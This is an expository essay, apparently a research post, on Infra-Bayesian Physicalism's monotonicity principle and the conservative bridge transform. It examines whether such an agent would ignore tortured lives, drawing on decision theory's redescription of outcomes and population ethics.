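- **Substitution:** if *θ* ∈ Θ, then χ *s*∗ *θ* ∈ Θ for every function *s* from Γ to Γ.

Substitution again means replacing *y* with *s*(*y*) and discarding any weight for which the replacement lies outside α. The hypothesis must leave open any answer that the physical world does not determine.

Suppose Γ is {1, 2, 3}. A hypothesis that allows (1, {1, 2, 3}) must also allow (2, {1, 2, 3}) and (3, {1, 2, 3}), because nothing physical distinguishes the three answers. These three pairs satisfy both conditions on their own, and no program runs in any of them. A hypothesis can also allow (1, {1}) alone, because α = {1} contains nothing to replace 1 with. Every program runs in that pair.

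To formulate the relaxed condition, Kosoy takes a hypothesis, treats α as if it were the physical history, and applies the original bridge transform. The original theory in effect required the result to match the hypothesis. Because the transform always adds possibilities in which more computations run, the hypothesis had to include those possibilities from the start. The new condition only requires the result to contain the hypothesis.

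The new condition still excludes some beliefs. Kosoy interprets it as requiring, roughly, that if P's output determines whether another program runs, then P runs too. Suppose a machine simulates a tortured life if and only if P outputs 1. An agent can't believe this and also believe that P isn't running. If P isn't running, α leaves its output open, so we can take a case where P outputs 0 and the simulation is off, and change the output to 1. The simulation is still off, but the machine should be running it.

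Averaging two computationalist hypotheses gives another one, and so does keeping only the contributions they share. Ogren counts this as weak evidence that the concept is natural.

### The conservative bridge transform

An agent also needs a way to get from a belief about physics to a computationalist hypothesis. Ogren calls the original bridge transform "liberal" and introduces a "conservative" one. It starts with a belief Ξ (xi) about physics and the outputs of programs, and has four steps:

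1. Apply the original bridge transform to get Br(Ξ).
2. Keep only the maximal contributions in Br(Ξ). A contribution is maximal if no other member of the set can be reached from it by adding weight or by moving weight to a larger α, where fewer computations run.
3. Apply every substitution *s* to these contributions, discard the weight that falls outside α, and include the results.
4. Add all averages of these contributions, the limits of those averages, and every contribution with lower weights.

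The second step is the main idea of the 2021 fix. The third makes the result satisfy the substitution condition, and Ogren describes the rest as bookkeeping. He proves that the result is always a computationalist hypothesis once we ignore the physical history, and that the conservative transform leaves every computationalist hypothesis unchanged. Every computationalist hypothesis, including those under which a particular program doesn't run, is therefore the result of applying the transform to some belief.

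Kosoy describes the new transform as assuming that a program doesn't run unless Ξ contains a reason why it must.

### The happy life and the tortured life again

Let H be the happy life and S the life of torture, and treat each as a program that outputs 0 or 1. The agent doesn't know either output. Suppose a machine displays H's output and nothing in the physical world depends on S. Γ has four elements, 00, 01, 10 and 11, with H's output first. If the machine displays 0, the history is consistent with 00 and 01.

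The original transform allows α to be {00, 01}, in which only H runs. It also allows {00} and {01}, in which S runs as well. The conservative transform keeps only {00, 01}, so the agent concludes that H is running and S is not. The same reasoning applies to the other three worlds. With the losses that the designers stated earlier, the agent's worst cases are:

| Outputs the physical world displays | Stated loss | Worst case, original transform | Worst case, conservative transform |
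|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| H only | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| S only | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| H and S | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The last column matches the stated losses, so the agent is no longer indifferent to torture. It would make sacrifices to end a tortured life even if nothing replaced it, and to stop someone from adding a tortured life alongside a happy one.

The agent can also treat hidden torture as unlikely. Suppose it assigns probability 0.99 to a hypothesis under which nothing depends on S, and 0.01 to one under which some unseen mechanism runs S. Its expected loss is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 10 = 5.05. Under the original transform, the expected loss would be 10, because the first hypothesis would also allow S to be running.

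Dropping the monotonicity principle would also give designers more choice in how to define a selfish agent's loss. If one copy of the agent has a loss of 0 and another has a loss of 10, Kosoy and Appel's formula counts only the better-off copy. Without the principle, designers could use the average, 5, or the worst-off copy's loss, 10. They could also rank an early death above a bad second day.

But exact copies still don't count, so the model would misrepresent the values of someone who thinks harming two identical victims is twice as bad as harming one.

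### More precise beliefs can now contradict vaguer ones

Under the original transform, an agent that became less uncertain never had to consider a possibility it had already excluded. Ogren shows with a small counterexample that this does not always hold under the conservative transform.

Let Γ be {1, 2} and let there be only one physical state, φ. The vaguer belief, ⊤, allows every contribution on the pairs (1, φ) and (2, φ). The more precise belief, Ξ, allows only (1, φ), so the agent is certain that 1 is correct. The results are:

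| Triple | What runs | Passes the original test under ⊤? | Kept by the conservative transform under ⊤? | Passes the original test under Ξ? | Kept by the conservative transform under Ξ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, {1, 2}, φ) | Nothing | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| (2, {1, 2}, φ) | Nothing | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| (1, {1}, φ) | Everything | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| (2, {2}, φ) | Everything | Yes | No | No | No |

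Under Ξ, the first triple fails because replacing 1 with 2 gives (2, φ), which Ξ doesn't allow. Only (1, {1}, φ) passes, so it is maximal. Under ⊤, all four pass, but the two in which nothing runs rank above the other two. So an agent with the vaguer belief ⊤ is sure that nothing runs, while an agent with the more precise belief Ξ is sure that everything does.

This affects decisions. Suppose the only program is S, and the loss is 5 if S doesn't run and 10 if it does. The agent's worst-case loss is then 5 under ⊤ and 10 under Ξ. Under the original transform, becoming less uncertain could never increase the worst-case loss.

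The result for Ξ makes some sense, since IBP holds that nobody can know a program's output unless something has computed it. The result for ⊤ is harder to defend. ⊤ represents complete ignorance about how programs and physics are related, and as Ogren notes, the conservative transform turns that ignorance into confidence that they are unrelated.

The other kind of refinement, moving to a more detailed description, also fails in the sealed box example. If the agent's description includes only the box, the conservative transform implies that P is not running. If the description also includes a chip that stores P's output, P is certainly running. Opening the box therefore adds a possibility that the coarse description had excluded. An agent can prepare for this by giving some probability to the hypothesis with the chip, but only if it has thought of that hypothesis in advance.

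Researchers would also have to revisit earlier results that use the monotonicity principle, including several proofs in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the theory to quantum physics. Ogren would like someone to find a list of properties that only one bridge transform satisfies. It might support the conservative transform or lead to a better one. For now, choosing between the two transforms means deciding which property to give up.

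### What the agent still can't learn

Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle reflects the fact that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't, which remains true in the new version. She expects this to limit the frequentist guarantees anyone can prove, meaning guarantees that hold whichever hypothesis is true and not just on average over the agent's prior.

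A repeated offer shows why. Each day, somebody offers the agent a benefit worth 1 if it runs a new life of torture, which raises the loss by 5 if that life isn't already running. If none of these lives is already running, the agent should refuse. If all of them are already running where they affect nothing the agent can observe, it should accept, because copies don't count. The agent can't learn from observation which of these worlds it is in.

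Regret is the gap between how well an agent does and how well the best policy would have done. If the agent accepts on a fraction *a* of days, its average daily regret is 4*a* in the first world and 1 − *a* in the second. The lowest average daily regret it can guarantee, whichever world it is in, is 0.8, which it achieves by accepting on a fifth of the days.

An agent with a prior would avoid such a compromise. It would refuse the first offer unless it thought the life was more than 80% likely to be running already. This is a large improvement on the original agent, which always acts as if the life were already running. But the agent's decision depends on its prior, and it would never see evidence that corrected a bad one.

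IBP still lacks guarantees about learning. Kosoy has sketched a definition of what learning would mean for IBP agents, but the sketch does not include a proof that any particular agent meets it. In the sketch, the agent first goes through a training phase, where it runs computations on a simulator as thought experiments, and then writes a program that will act in the world. It learns about mathematics rather than physics because a physical experiment might do irreversible harm.

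Ogren argues that a physicalist agent would naturally avoid "mindcrime", harming people by simulating them in the course of its own reasoning. If a detailed simulation would incur a large loss, the agent could learn what it needs by rougher methods. This argument requires the non-monotonic version, since under the original principle running a simulation never increases the loss. But an agent that avoids harmful simulations can't experiment freely, and Kosoy's definition ignores the side effects of computations during training, including any suffering in them. Ogren suggests that the agent might have to disregard mindcrime on a single trusted computer. A guarantee of learning might therefore require exempting some of the computations that the new version was meant to count as bad.

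### Changing the worst-case rule instead

The original agent's indifference depends on both the bridge transform and the worst-case rule, so somebody could keep the transform and replace the rule. Going back to a single probability distribution doesn't work, because nearly every program then counts as running. Ogren also mentions the "grain of truth" problem. An agent with only one distribution generally can't give any probability to the true state of the universe it is inside, so its hypotheses will all be false.

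The softer rule from the Stanford Encyclopedia, which averages the best and worst cases, does better. Applied to the four worlds under the original transform, with equal weight on each case, it gives:

| What is known to run | Worst case | Best case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| H only | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| S only | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| H and S | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The torture world is now worse than the empty one, but the weight on the best case also determines how much suffering matters compared with happiness. If that weight is *w*, running S raises the loss by 5*w* and running H lowers it by 5(1 − *w*). At *w* = 0.1, a happy life counts nine times as much as a tortured life that the designers considered equally important. Only equal weights preserve the relative importance the designers gave to suffering and happiness, so the designers can't choose the agent's level of caution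 separately from its values.

The softer rule also violates Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of uncertainty aversion. Suppose an urn holds balls of three colours in an unknown mixture, and a correct bet wins $100. A bet on red is worth 100*w*, and so is a bet on black, since the urn might hold only that colour or none of it. Tossing a coin to choose between red and black is worth 50*w*, because the chance of winning is at most one half, so the player prefers either bet to the hedge. IBP would need a further repair, because its sets include a contribution with zero weight. That contribution has an expected loss of zero, so with non-negative losses it would always be the best case.

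The commenter who compared hellish environments to a minefield proposes a different rule, which sets utility to zero at the environment's most random state and has the agent assume that things turn out as close to zero as they could. The agent would then be pessimistic about good prospects and optimistic about bad ones. He argues that pessimism normally makes sense because random changes to something well organised, such as a city or a human body, usually make it worse. But on a test with five choices per question, random guessing scores 20%, so somebody who scores less than that would gain from changing a few answers at random.

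This rule makes the agent optimistic about harm. Between a certain utility of −3 and a prospect whose utility could be anywhere from −100 to −2, it scores the second at −2 and chooses it. It also can't distinguish between prospects that might turn out good or bad. Suppose one option yields −1 or 100 depending on an unknown fact, and another yields −100 or 1. The first is better in both cases, but if the agent considers every probability for that fact, each option could have an expected utility of zero, so the rule scores them equally.

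The rule does even worse when combined with the original bridge transform. Suppose the empty world is the most random state, so that it has utility 0, H alone has 5, S alone has −5, and both together have 0. Whichever computations the agent knows are running, it must allow for the possibility that H and S both run, which has utility 0. It therefore scores all four worlds at zero and no longer cares about happiness either. The commenter intended his proposal for infra-Bayesian agents in general, and he says he doesn't know how it would affect the theory's proofs.

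## Can the preferences be redescribed so that they fit the principle?

Some of the preferences can be redescribed to fit the monotonicity principle. Somebody who objects to a life of torture may really be objecting to the loss of a happy life that could have replaced it, which fits the principle. Kosoy has suggested this redescription and a stranger one about who experiences the torture. She and Appel have also suggested one based on doubt that death is final. These proposals accommodate some judgements about resources and about one's own death, but none explains why a world with only a tortured person in it seems worse than an empty world. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* drops the principle, so redescription mainly matters to people who want to keep the original bridge transform.

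### A mother with one treat

Decision theorists were redescribing outcomes long before IBP. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) describes a mother who has one indivisible treat and two children. She is indifferent between giving it to her daughter and giving it to her son, but she would rather toss a coin than do either. If the treat has a utility of 8 whichever child gets it, the toss also has an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 8 = 8, so expected utility theory can't represent her preference for the toss.

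The theory can represent the mother's preference for a coin toss if the outcomes include how the child got the treat. Suppose a treat won in a fair toss is worth 10, and a treat that the mother simply hands over is worth 8. She prefers the toss because it is worth 10. This description also explains why she tosses only once. If she cared only about which child got the treat, she would still prefer another toss to handing it over after the coin came down for her daughter, and the same would be true after every toss. Under the finer description, her daughter has already won fairly, so a second toss would gain nothing.

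The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz traces apparent violations like this one to the assumption that utility depends only on material goods. He would rather keep the expected utility rule and put limits on the utility function, but he allows that counting only material goods and changing the rule may be more convenient in some applications.

### How to make any preference consistent

Broome (1991), in *Weighing goods*, discusses a man, Maurice, whose preferences seem to go in a circle. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. We can remove the circle by splitting "home" into two outcomes, "home after turning down Rome" and "home after turning down the mountains". From best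 to worst, his ranking is now home after turning down Rome, Rome, the mountains, and home after turning down the mountains.

But any circular preferences can be redescribed this way, so transitivity no longer rules anything out. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) describes an investor, Herb, who wants only the highest return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb's preferences are as transitive as Maurice's. Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that this flexibility has a drawback, since "no longer is zero the same as zero".

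A monotonicity principle can become empty in the same way. The dieter who prefers a menu without burgers could say that the longer menu doesn't contain the option she wants, which is salad when no burger is available. Neither menu then contains the other, so a rule about adding options doesn't apply to her choice. Similarly, adding a person to a world changes the circumstances of everyone already there. If every such change produced a different life, the larger world would no longer contain the smaller one, and the principle would never apply.

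Broome answers that rationality limits which differences may count. Two outcomes are distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. We could instead let people draw any distinctions they like but require them to be indifferent where no such difference exists, which Broome regards as essentially the same condition. For him, a difference counts if it affects how good the outcome is. Cowardice plausibly makes staying at home worse, so Maurice may treat staying at home as two different outcomes. Herb may not divide up buying Fiat shares in this way, because Volkswagen's presence on the list doesn't change what the shares will earn.

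Accepting this answer means giving up the idea that rationality is only consistency. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs Broome's argument as a dilemma for anyone who holds that idea. If redescription has no limits, every set of preferences is consistent, but if it has limits, some preferences are irrational whatever else the person prefers. Mamou thinks the dilemma can be avoided, because decision theory assumes from the start that the description of a problem includes everything relevant to the agent. On his view, we can't use decision theory to judge whether a description is legitimate, and we need a separate theory for that.

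Deciding which differences count is also hard. In a variation by Filipović, Maurice knows that if he turned down the mountains, he would spend the day at home watching a documentary about them and feel silly rather than cowardly. Whether this feeling makes it rational to split the outcome depends on whether it makes staying at home worse, and that seems to depend on whether it is reasonable for him to mind. Filipović concludes that attempts to limit redescription are either too permissive or unjustified.

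A person may also lack the good reason that would justify their preferences. James Dreier objects that Maurice might never have thought about cowardice and might just have failed to notice that his preferences were circular. They would still be irrational, even though someone else could have the same preferences for a good reason. Dreier would therefore ask Maurice what he cares about. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, think this works in simple cases but doubt that people could answer such questions about complicated gambles.

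### Redescribing only half of a choice

Baccelli and Mongin have a further complaint, that redescriptions are often incomplete. Their example is a pair of choices devised by the economist Allais. Somebody draws one of 100 numbered balls, and the prizes, in millions of francs, are:

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
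| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to choose A over B, because A is certain to pay, but to choose D over C. This combination violates expected utility theory. A and B pay the same on balls 12 to 100, as do C and D, so under the theory those balls shouldn't affect either choice. On the other balls, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D.

The usual redescription adds regret. Someone who chose B and drew ball 11 would regret giving up a guaranteed fortune, while someone who chose D would probably have won nothing anyway. The zero under B therefore becomes "nothing, with regret", and the choices no longer conflict. But Baccelli and Mongin point out that someone who chose A should also feel regret if she draws one of the first ten balls, since B would have paid five times as much. Once every regret is included, the result depends on how they balance. Using existing theories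 of regret and disappointment instead of the informal story, Baccelli and Mongin find that the redescription can save the principle or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both.

They also want a redescription to do more than stop a principle from applying. Ideally, the principle would require the puzzling preference once we have described the outcomes properly. By this standard, saying that the dieter's two menus have no dish in common achieves very little.

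IBP allows less relabelling than these examples do. An agent's loss depends only on which computations run and what they output, so adding "unfairly" or "with regret" can distinguish two worlds only if their computations also differ. Kosoy and Appel's proposals therefore reinterpret the situation in which people judge the torture world rather than relabel the world itself.

### Room for only so many lives

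In one proposal, Kosoy says that people dislike bad lives because computing capacity is limited. The way the universe expands makes it effectively finite, so it can run only finitely many computations. Even an agent that assigns no negative values then has a reason to avoid some computations, since they take up capacity that better ones could use. Kosoy adds that an infinite universe would tend to run every possible computation whatever the agent did, so the agent can mostly ignore that possibility.

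Take a world with room for two lives, where each happy life is worth 1 and a tortured life is worth 0:

| First place | Second place | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Happy life | Different happy life | 2 |
| Happy life | Tortured life | 1 |
| Happy life | Empty | 1 |
| Tortured life | Empty | 0 |
| Empty | Empty | 0 |

No addition lowers the total, so these values obey the monotonicity principle. But if a second happy life could fill the same place, filling it with a tortured one leaves the total 1 lower than it could have been. This opportunity cost explains how a person could object to torture and still have monotone values. Kosoy and Appel use the same opportunity cost to argue that a monotonic AI would serve its user fairly well.

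If no second happy life is available, the tortured life displaces nothing, so the proposal ranks it equal to an empty place. To explain why people still object to the torture, the proposal has to assume they believe something good would always have filled the space. But a finite universe isn't necessarily full, and people object to torture without first considering whether another life could use the space.

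The experiment by Caviola and colleagues gives some evidence against this explanation. Participants objected more strongly to adding an extremely unhappy person to an empty world than to adding one to a world of ten billion. If they had been worried about room, they should have objected more in the crowded world. They may have thought that one more person hardly matters among ten billion, but that reason doesn't involve displaced happiness.

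The proposal can't capture how bad a bad life is, either. In the table, no life is worth less than 0. If mild misery and torture are both worth 0, displacing a happy life means a loss of 1 in either case. We could make mild misery worth 0.3, so that putting a mildly miserable life where a happy one could have been means a loss of only 0.7. But then adding a mildly miserable life to an empty world counts as an improvement. And however terrible the torture, the loss from one tortured life can never exceed the value of the happy life it displaces, so these can't be the values of somebody who would give up ten happy lives to prevent one tortured life of the same size.

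A large universe makes the difficulty worse for an agent that ignores copies. A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* describes how an agent that discounts copies might fill such a universe by running the best lives first, then slightly less satisfying ones, and so on as it ran out of lives that were different enough. The essay's author replies that this might involve torturing some people to give others new kinds of good experience. He guesses that large enough negative values for suffering would mostly prevent this, but a monotonic agent cannot assign negative values.

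Limited room also does little to explain preferences about one's own life. A respondent in the time trade-off who gives up healthy years to avoid ten bad ones isn't saving those ten years for something better, because her alternative is to be dead. She might want to free a hospital bed for another patient, but that is a preference about other people.

### Doubt that death is final

Kosoy and Appel's proposal about death fits such a respondent better. Nobody has learned from experience that her own death is final, because she has not died before. An open-minded agent should therefore give some probability to surviving death in some form. Even if true death is the worst possible outcome, her expected utility from dying is then slightly higher than the utility of true death.

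For example, let true death have a loss of 10, and let there be a 0.2 chance that what looks like death leads to a state with a loss of 4. The expected loss of dying is then

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8,

so a life with a loss of 9 is worse than dying. Because the person will die eventually in any case, the figure of 9 must already include whatever follows that life. The preference depends on the size of her doubt:

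| Chance that death leads to the better state | Expected loss of dying | Is a life with a loss of 9 worse? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 8.8 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 9.4 | No |
| 0.01 | 9.94 | No |
| 0 | 10 | No |

In an IBP agent, this doubt has to be an ordinary probability assigned to a hypothesis in which the agent's program keeps running. If the agent's uncertainty about surviving were Knightian, then under the worst-case rule it would consider only the possibility that it didn't survive, and dying would again have a loss of 10.

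This proposal lets a monotonic agent prefer death to prolonged agony, which limited room can't do. But it attributes a particular belief to everybody who has this preference. In the example, they must believe that the chance of the better state is above one in six, or above one in ten if that state is perfect, with a loss of 0. Somebody who is certain that death is the end, and would still choose it over agony, doesn't fit the model. We could insist that her choice reveals doubts, but we could explain nearly any preference for death that way. Dreier's advice about Maurice seems right here too, and we should ask her what she believes.

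The model also cannot represent fear of a bad afterlife. No state has a loss above 10, the loss for not existing, so endless punishment after death would be at most as bad as not existing. An agent with these values would never choose to keep living in pain because it feared hell more than nonexistence.

Kosoy and Appel say that similar reasoning applies to agents that care about more than themselves. Such an agent might suspect that an apparently empty world contains something good. But this redescription is incomplete in the way that Baccelli and Mongin criticise, because a torture world might also contain something good. If each world has a 0.2 chance of containing a hidden happy life that lowers its loss to 4, both have an expected loss of 8.8 and the agent is still indifferent between them. To prefer the empty world, the agent would have to think that hidden happiness is more likely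 there, and the presence of a tortured person in the other world gives it no obvious reason to think so.

### The dead copy

Kosoy's last proposal, which she placed at the weird end of her list, is that people are confused when they think hell is worse than death. People in hell might have no qualia, meaning that nothing feels like anything to them. She connects this with the view that only the best-off future copy of a person matters, which she considers natural for a physicalist. If we imagine that everyone always has a "dead copy" too, then whenever something worse than death seems to happen to someone, their experience passes to the dead copy and they feel nothing.

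Suppose someone assigns a loss of 0 to a good life, 4 to a dull one, 6 to death and 10 to torture. With the dead copy always available, her loss is whichever is lower, the loss of her apparent life or the loss of death:

| What seems to happen | Her original loss | Loss with a dead copy |
|---|---|---|
| Good life | 0 | 0 |
| Dull life | 4 | 4 |
| Death | 6 | 6 |
| Torture | 10 | 6 |

Death is now tied for the worst outcome, as the principle requires. The proposal preserves her judgement in a sense, because she can still believe that torture would be worse than death if anybody felt it, but it implies that nobody ever does. Accepting the proposal would change her choices, since she would no longer give up a healthy year, or anything else, to die instead of being tortured. A doctor who accepted it would see no benefit in ending the worst pain unless the patient could go on to a life better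 than death.

In Broome's terms, the proposal requires indifference between death and anything that seems worse. Justifying that requirement takes a reason to think the difference between them doesn't matter, but agony seems as good a reason for a preference as anybody could have. The view that only the best-off copy counts can't provide that justification by itself. In IBP, a copy of somebody exists when the universe runs her program. The universe runs the tortured person's program but none for the dead copy. If minds are computations, as the theory assumes, the tortured person's experience should exist too.

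The proposal has odd consequences for pain that ends. Suppose two patients spend a day in the same agony. One recovers and lives happily for decades, so her life as a whole is much better than death. The other gets steadily worse until she dies, and her life from that day on is worse than death. If experience follows the best-off continuation, the first patient feels the pain and the second doesn't, although nothing about them differs until the next day. We could avoid this by comparing each moment with death separately. But then neither patient feels anything that day, and the one who recovers is wrong when she remembers how much it hurt.

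## Should the principle overrule human judgement, or not apply to humans?

Redescription is meant to show that people's judgements agree with the monotonicity principle. A defender of the original theory could instead accept that they disagree and conclude either that people are mistaken to think a tortured life can make a world worse, or that the principle applies to a different kind of agent. Calling the judgement a mistake requires an argument about value, and the arguments so far are weak. Exempting people from the principle is more plausible, but it explains only their preferences about their own lives, and it makes their values harder to give to a machine.

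### An accident of evolution

A commenter on Kosoy's review of her theory suggested that people prefer non-existence to suffering because of a flaw in how they evolved. Our ancestors faced dangers that could end nearly all their chances of leaving descendants. Their brains couldn't work out the reproductive consequences of every action, so they evolved an overwhelming aversion to certain kinds of suffering instead. This aversion usually kept them alive, but it could become strong enough to make them prefer death. Natural selection did little to correct this, because anyone in that state probably wouldn't have had many more descendants anyway. The commenter concludes that if brains had evolved with unlimited computing power, they would never have preferred non-existence, but calls the idea "pretty handwave-y" and doesn't claim much confidence in it.

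This may be roughly how the aversion arose. To show that it is a mistake, we would also have to assume that people ought to want whatever a better-designed product of evolution would want. Even then, the conclusion is too strong, because natural selection favours genes, and full siblings share on average half their genes by descent. If somebody's death would save three siblings who would otherwise die childless, a gene that led her to accept it would save 1.5 copies of itself on average for each copy lost. Evolution with unlimited computing power would therefore produce agents that sometimes chose to die.

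The argument also discredits the wish to go on existing, because natural selection explains that wish at least as well as it explains the dread of agony. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street includes the belief that we have reason to promote our own survival among the judgements that evolution explains. If an evolutionary origin makes a preference unreliable, people's fear of death can't support a theory that ranks death at the bottom, and if it doesn't, their dread of torture is still a reason to reject that ranking.

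The mathematics behind the ranking shows only that an agent with the original bridge transform and the worst-case rule can't act on a preference against running a computation. It doesn't show that the preference is wrong, just as a flower judge's colour blindness doesn't show that colour is irrelevant to which flower is best. A defender could reply that the ranking comes from mathematics and not from anybody's fear of death, but would still need to show that the preference is wrong.

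The evolutionary explanation is about people's aversion to their own suffering. But people in the surveys also thought it bad to add a miserable stranger to an empty world, where they themselves would neither suffer nor die. Dismissing that judgement would require a separate explanation of why compassion misleads them.

Kosoy has a different reason to take the theory seriously. In her review of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (IBP), she conjectures that all sufficiently advanced minds eventually converge on one type, and IBP is her best guess at that type. If she is right, people who reject the monotonicity principle might just be at an early stage of that convergence. However, minds could converge on one way of reasoning about the physical world and still want different things. The 2025 non-monotonic version makes this easier to imagine, because its agents are physicalists that can count some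 computations as bad.

### What makes a preference a mistake?

Economists face a similar question when people's choices don't fit their models. They have traditionally assumed that people have stable preferences that don't depend on context, and judged policies by how well they satisfy those preferences. When experiments cast doubt on this assumption, many economists treated the choices that didn't fit as mistakes and tried to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach tacitly models a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In this model, the shell causes the errors, so removing them is supposed to reveal what the inner agent wanted.

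Suppose a customer in a cafeteria takes whichever dessert is at the front of the counter, cake or fruit. To correct her choices, an economist has to know which she really prefers. Even if she had perfect attention and self-control, her choices might not show this, because she may have no preference that is independent of the layout.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman questioned this critique, including its claim that purified preferences have no basis in psychology. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *On the Econ within*, answered that his defence also relied on an inner rational agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, tries to keep the idea of purification without the inner agent. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On his account, purified preferences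 need only be structurally rational, so we need not assume that she has a perfect reasoner inside her.

Beck's proposal works well for Hsee's dinnerware. A shopper who offers less for the larger set already wants more usable plates, so her offer conflicts with that preference, and she will probably change it once she sees both sets. Someone who ranks the torture world below the empty one may have no such conflict. Her ranking can be complete and transitive, and she can keep it however long she thinks about it.

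She does have a conflict if she also accepts the monotonicity principle, perhaps because she finds the rest of IBP convincing. Structural rationality then requires her to give something up, but it doesn't determine whether she should stop objecting to the torture world or reject the principle. A theorist who makes that choice for her is no longer working out what she already wanted.

She might also be wrong about the facts. If the universe already contained an exact copy of the tortured life, and she thought copies didn't matter, she would have no reason to object to running it again. But learning about the copy would correct her belief about what exists, and she could still prefer a world that really was empty. To call that preference a mistake, a theorist needs a view about which lives make a world better or worse.

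### Adding lives worth living

Population ethics, the branch of philosophy about how many people there should be and how well off, includes a principle much like the one in IBP. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit used the term "mere addition" for cases where an outcome contains extra people whose lives are worth living, who affect nobody else and whose existence involves no social injustice. The mere addition principle is that mere addition never makes an outcome worse. Parfit found it hard to believe that the existence of these extra people could be bad.

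Michael Huemer defends a close relative of this principle in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008). In his version, the people who already exist also become slightly better off. He compares three worlds, in which a welfare level above zero means that a life is worth living:

| World | Welfare levels | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same million at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
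| Z | All 100 million at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

According to Huemer, A+ is better than A, because everyone in A gains and the newcomers have lives worth living. He also argues that Z is better than A+, because the same people have more welfare in total and on average, and it is spread more equally. If "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A, although everyone in Z has a life barely worth living. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. Huemer accepts it, but others see it as a reason to reject one of his premises. So even a principle that covers only good additions is controversial.

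The monotonicity principle in IBP covers bad additions as well as good ones. Suppose a life with welfare *w* is added and nobody else is affected. Mere addition implies that the larger world is no worse if *w* > 0. The IBP principle implies this for every *w*, even if the new life is one of torture. An argument for mere addition therefore supports the IBP principle only where *w* is positive.

One of Huemer's arguments even counts against the IBP principle. To support the step from A to A+, he proposes that one world is better than another if everyone who would exist in either would rationally prefer it out of self-interest. The original million prefer 101 to 100, and the newcomers prefer their lives to never existing. Now compare the empty world with the torture world. The tortured person is the only one who would exist in either, and if she would rationally prefer never to have existed,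 the empty world is better. (Some philosophers doubt that anyone can sensibly compare her life with never existing, but that doubt would undermine the argument for adding happy people too.)

Many philosophers also believe in an asymmetry between happy and miserable lives. They think that the misery a child would suffer is a reason not to create her, but that the happiness she would enjoy is no reason to create her. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. The main positions, for a life that affects nobody else, are:

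| View | Adding a happy life | Adding a miserable life |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | Neither better nor worse | Worse |
| Total welfare is what matters | Better | Worse |
| Mere addition principle | Not worse | No verdict |
| Monotonicity principle in IBP | Not worse | Not worse |

The IBP principle reverses the asymmetry. An agent that obeys it may have a reason to create a happy life, but the misery in a life is never in itself a reason not to create it. Average utilitarianism, on which only average welfare matters, comes closest to this view. It implies that adding a miserable person is good if everyone else is even more miserable, but bad if everyone else is happy. Population ethics therefore offers little support for letting the principle overrule human judgement, because population ethicists disagree mainly about happy lives rather than miserable ones.

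### Agents at the centre of their own world

Kosoy has also suggested that people are not physicalist agents, and that this might be why they took so long to come up with science. If she is right, IBP could be a good theory of how a machine should reason without being a model of human values.

On this view, people are Cartesian agents living in a physical universe. A person's hypotheses predict what she will observe if she acts in various ways, and her loss function assigns a loss to each history of her actions and observations. This setup doesn't require monotonicity, so she could assign a loss of 0 to a good life, 6 to a painless death and 10 to a life of torture. In IBP, the agent can't prevent the worst case because the torture might be running somewhere it can't observe. A Cartesian agent that cares only about its own experience can tell whether it is being tortured, so it can act to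 prevent torture and can prefer death to it.

This accounts for people in the health studies who would give up healthy years to avoid bad ones, but not for the judgement about the empty world, which contains nobody to observe anything. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy herself criticises the Cartesian framework for letting losses depend only on what the agent observes, since she cares about suffering people even if she can't see them.

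We could let the loss depend on unobserved parts of the world that the agent's hypothesis describes. But that exposes the agent to the ontological crisis that IBP avoids by assigning value to computations.

People don't reason much like Cartesian agents in other ways, either. They don't doubt the laws of physics when a towel covers their eyes, and they can treat the fact that evolution explains their own existence as evidence for it. But it took centuries of science for people to reason this way, and a Cartesian agent might also learn to think like a physicalist.

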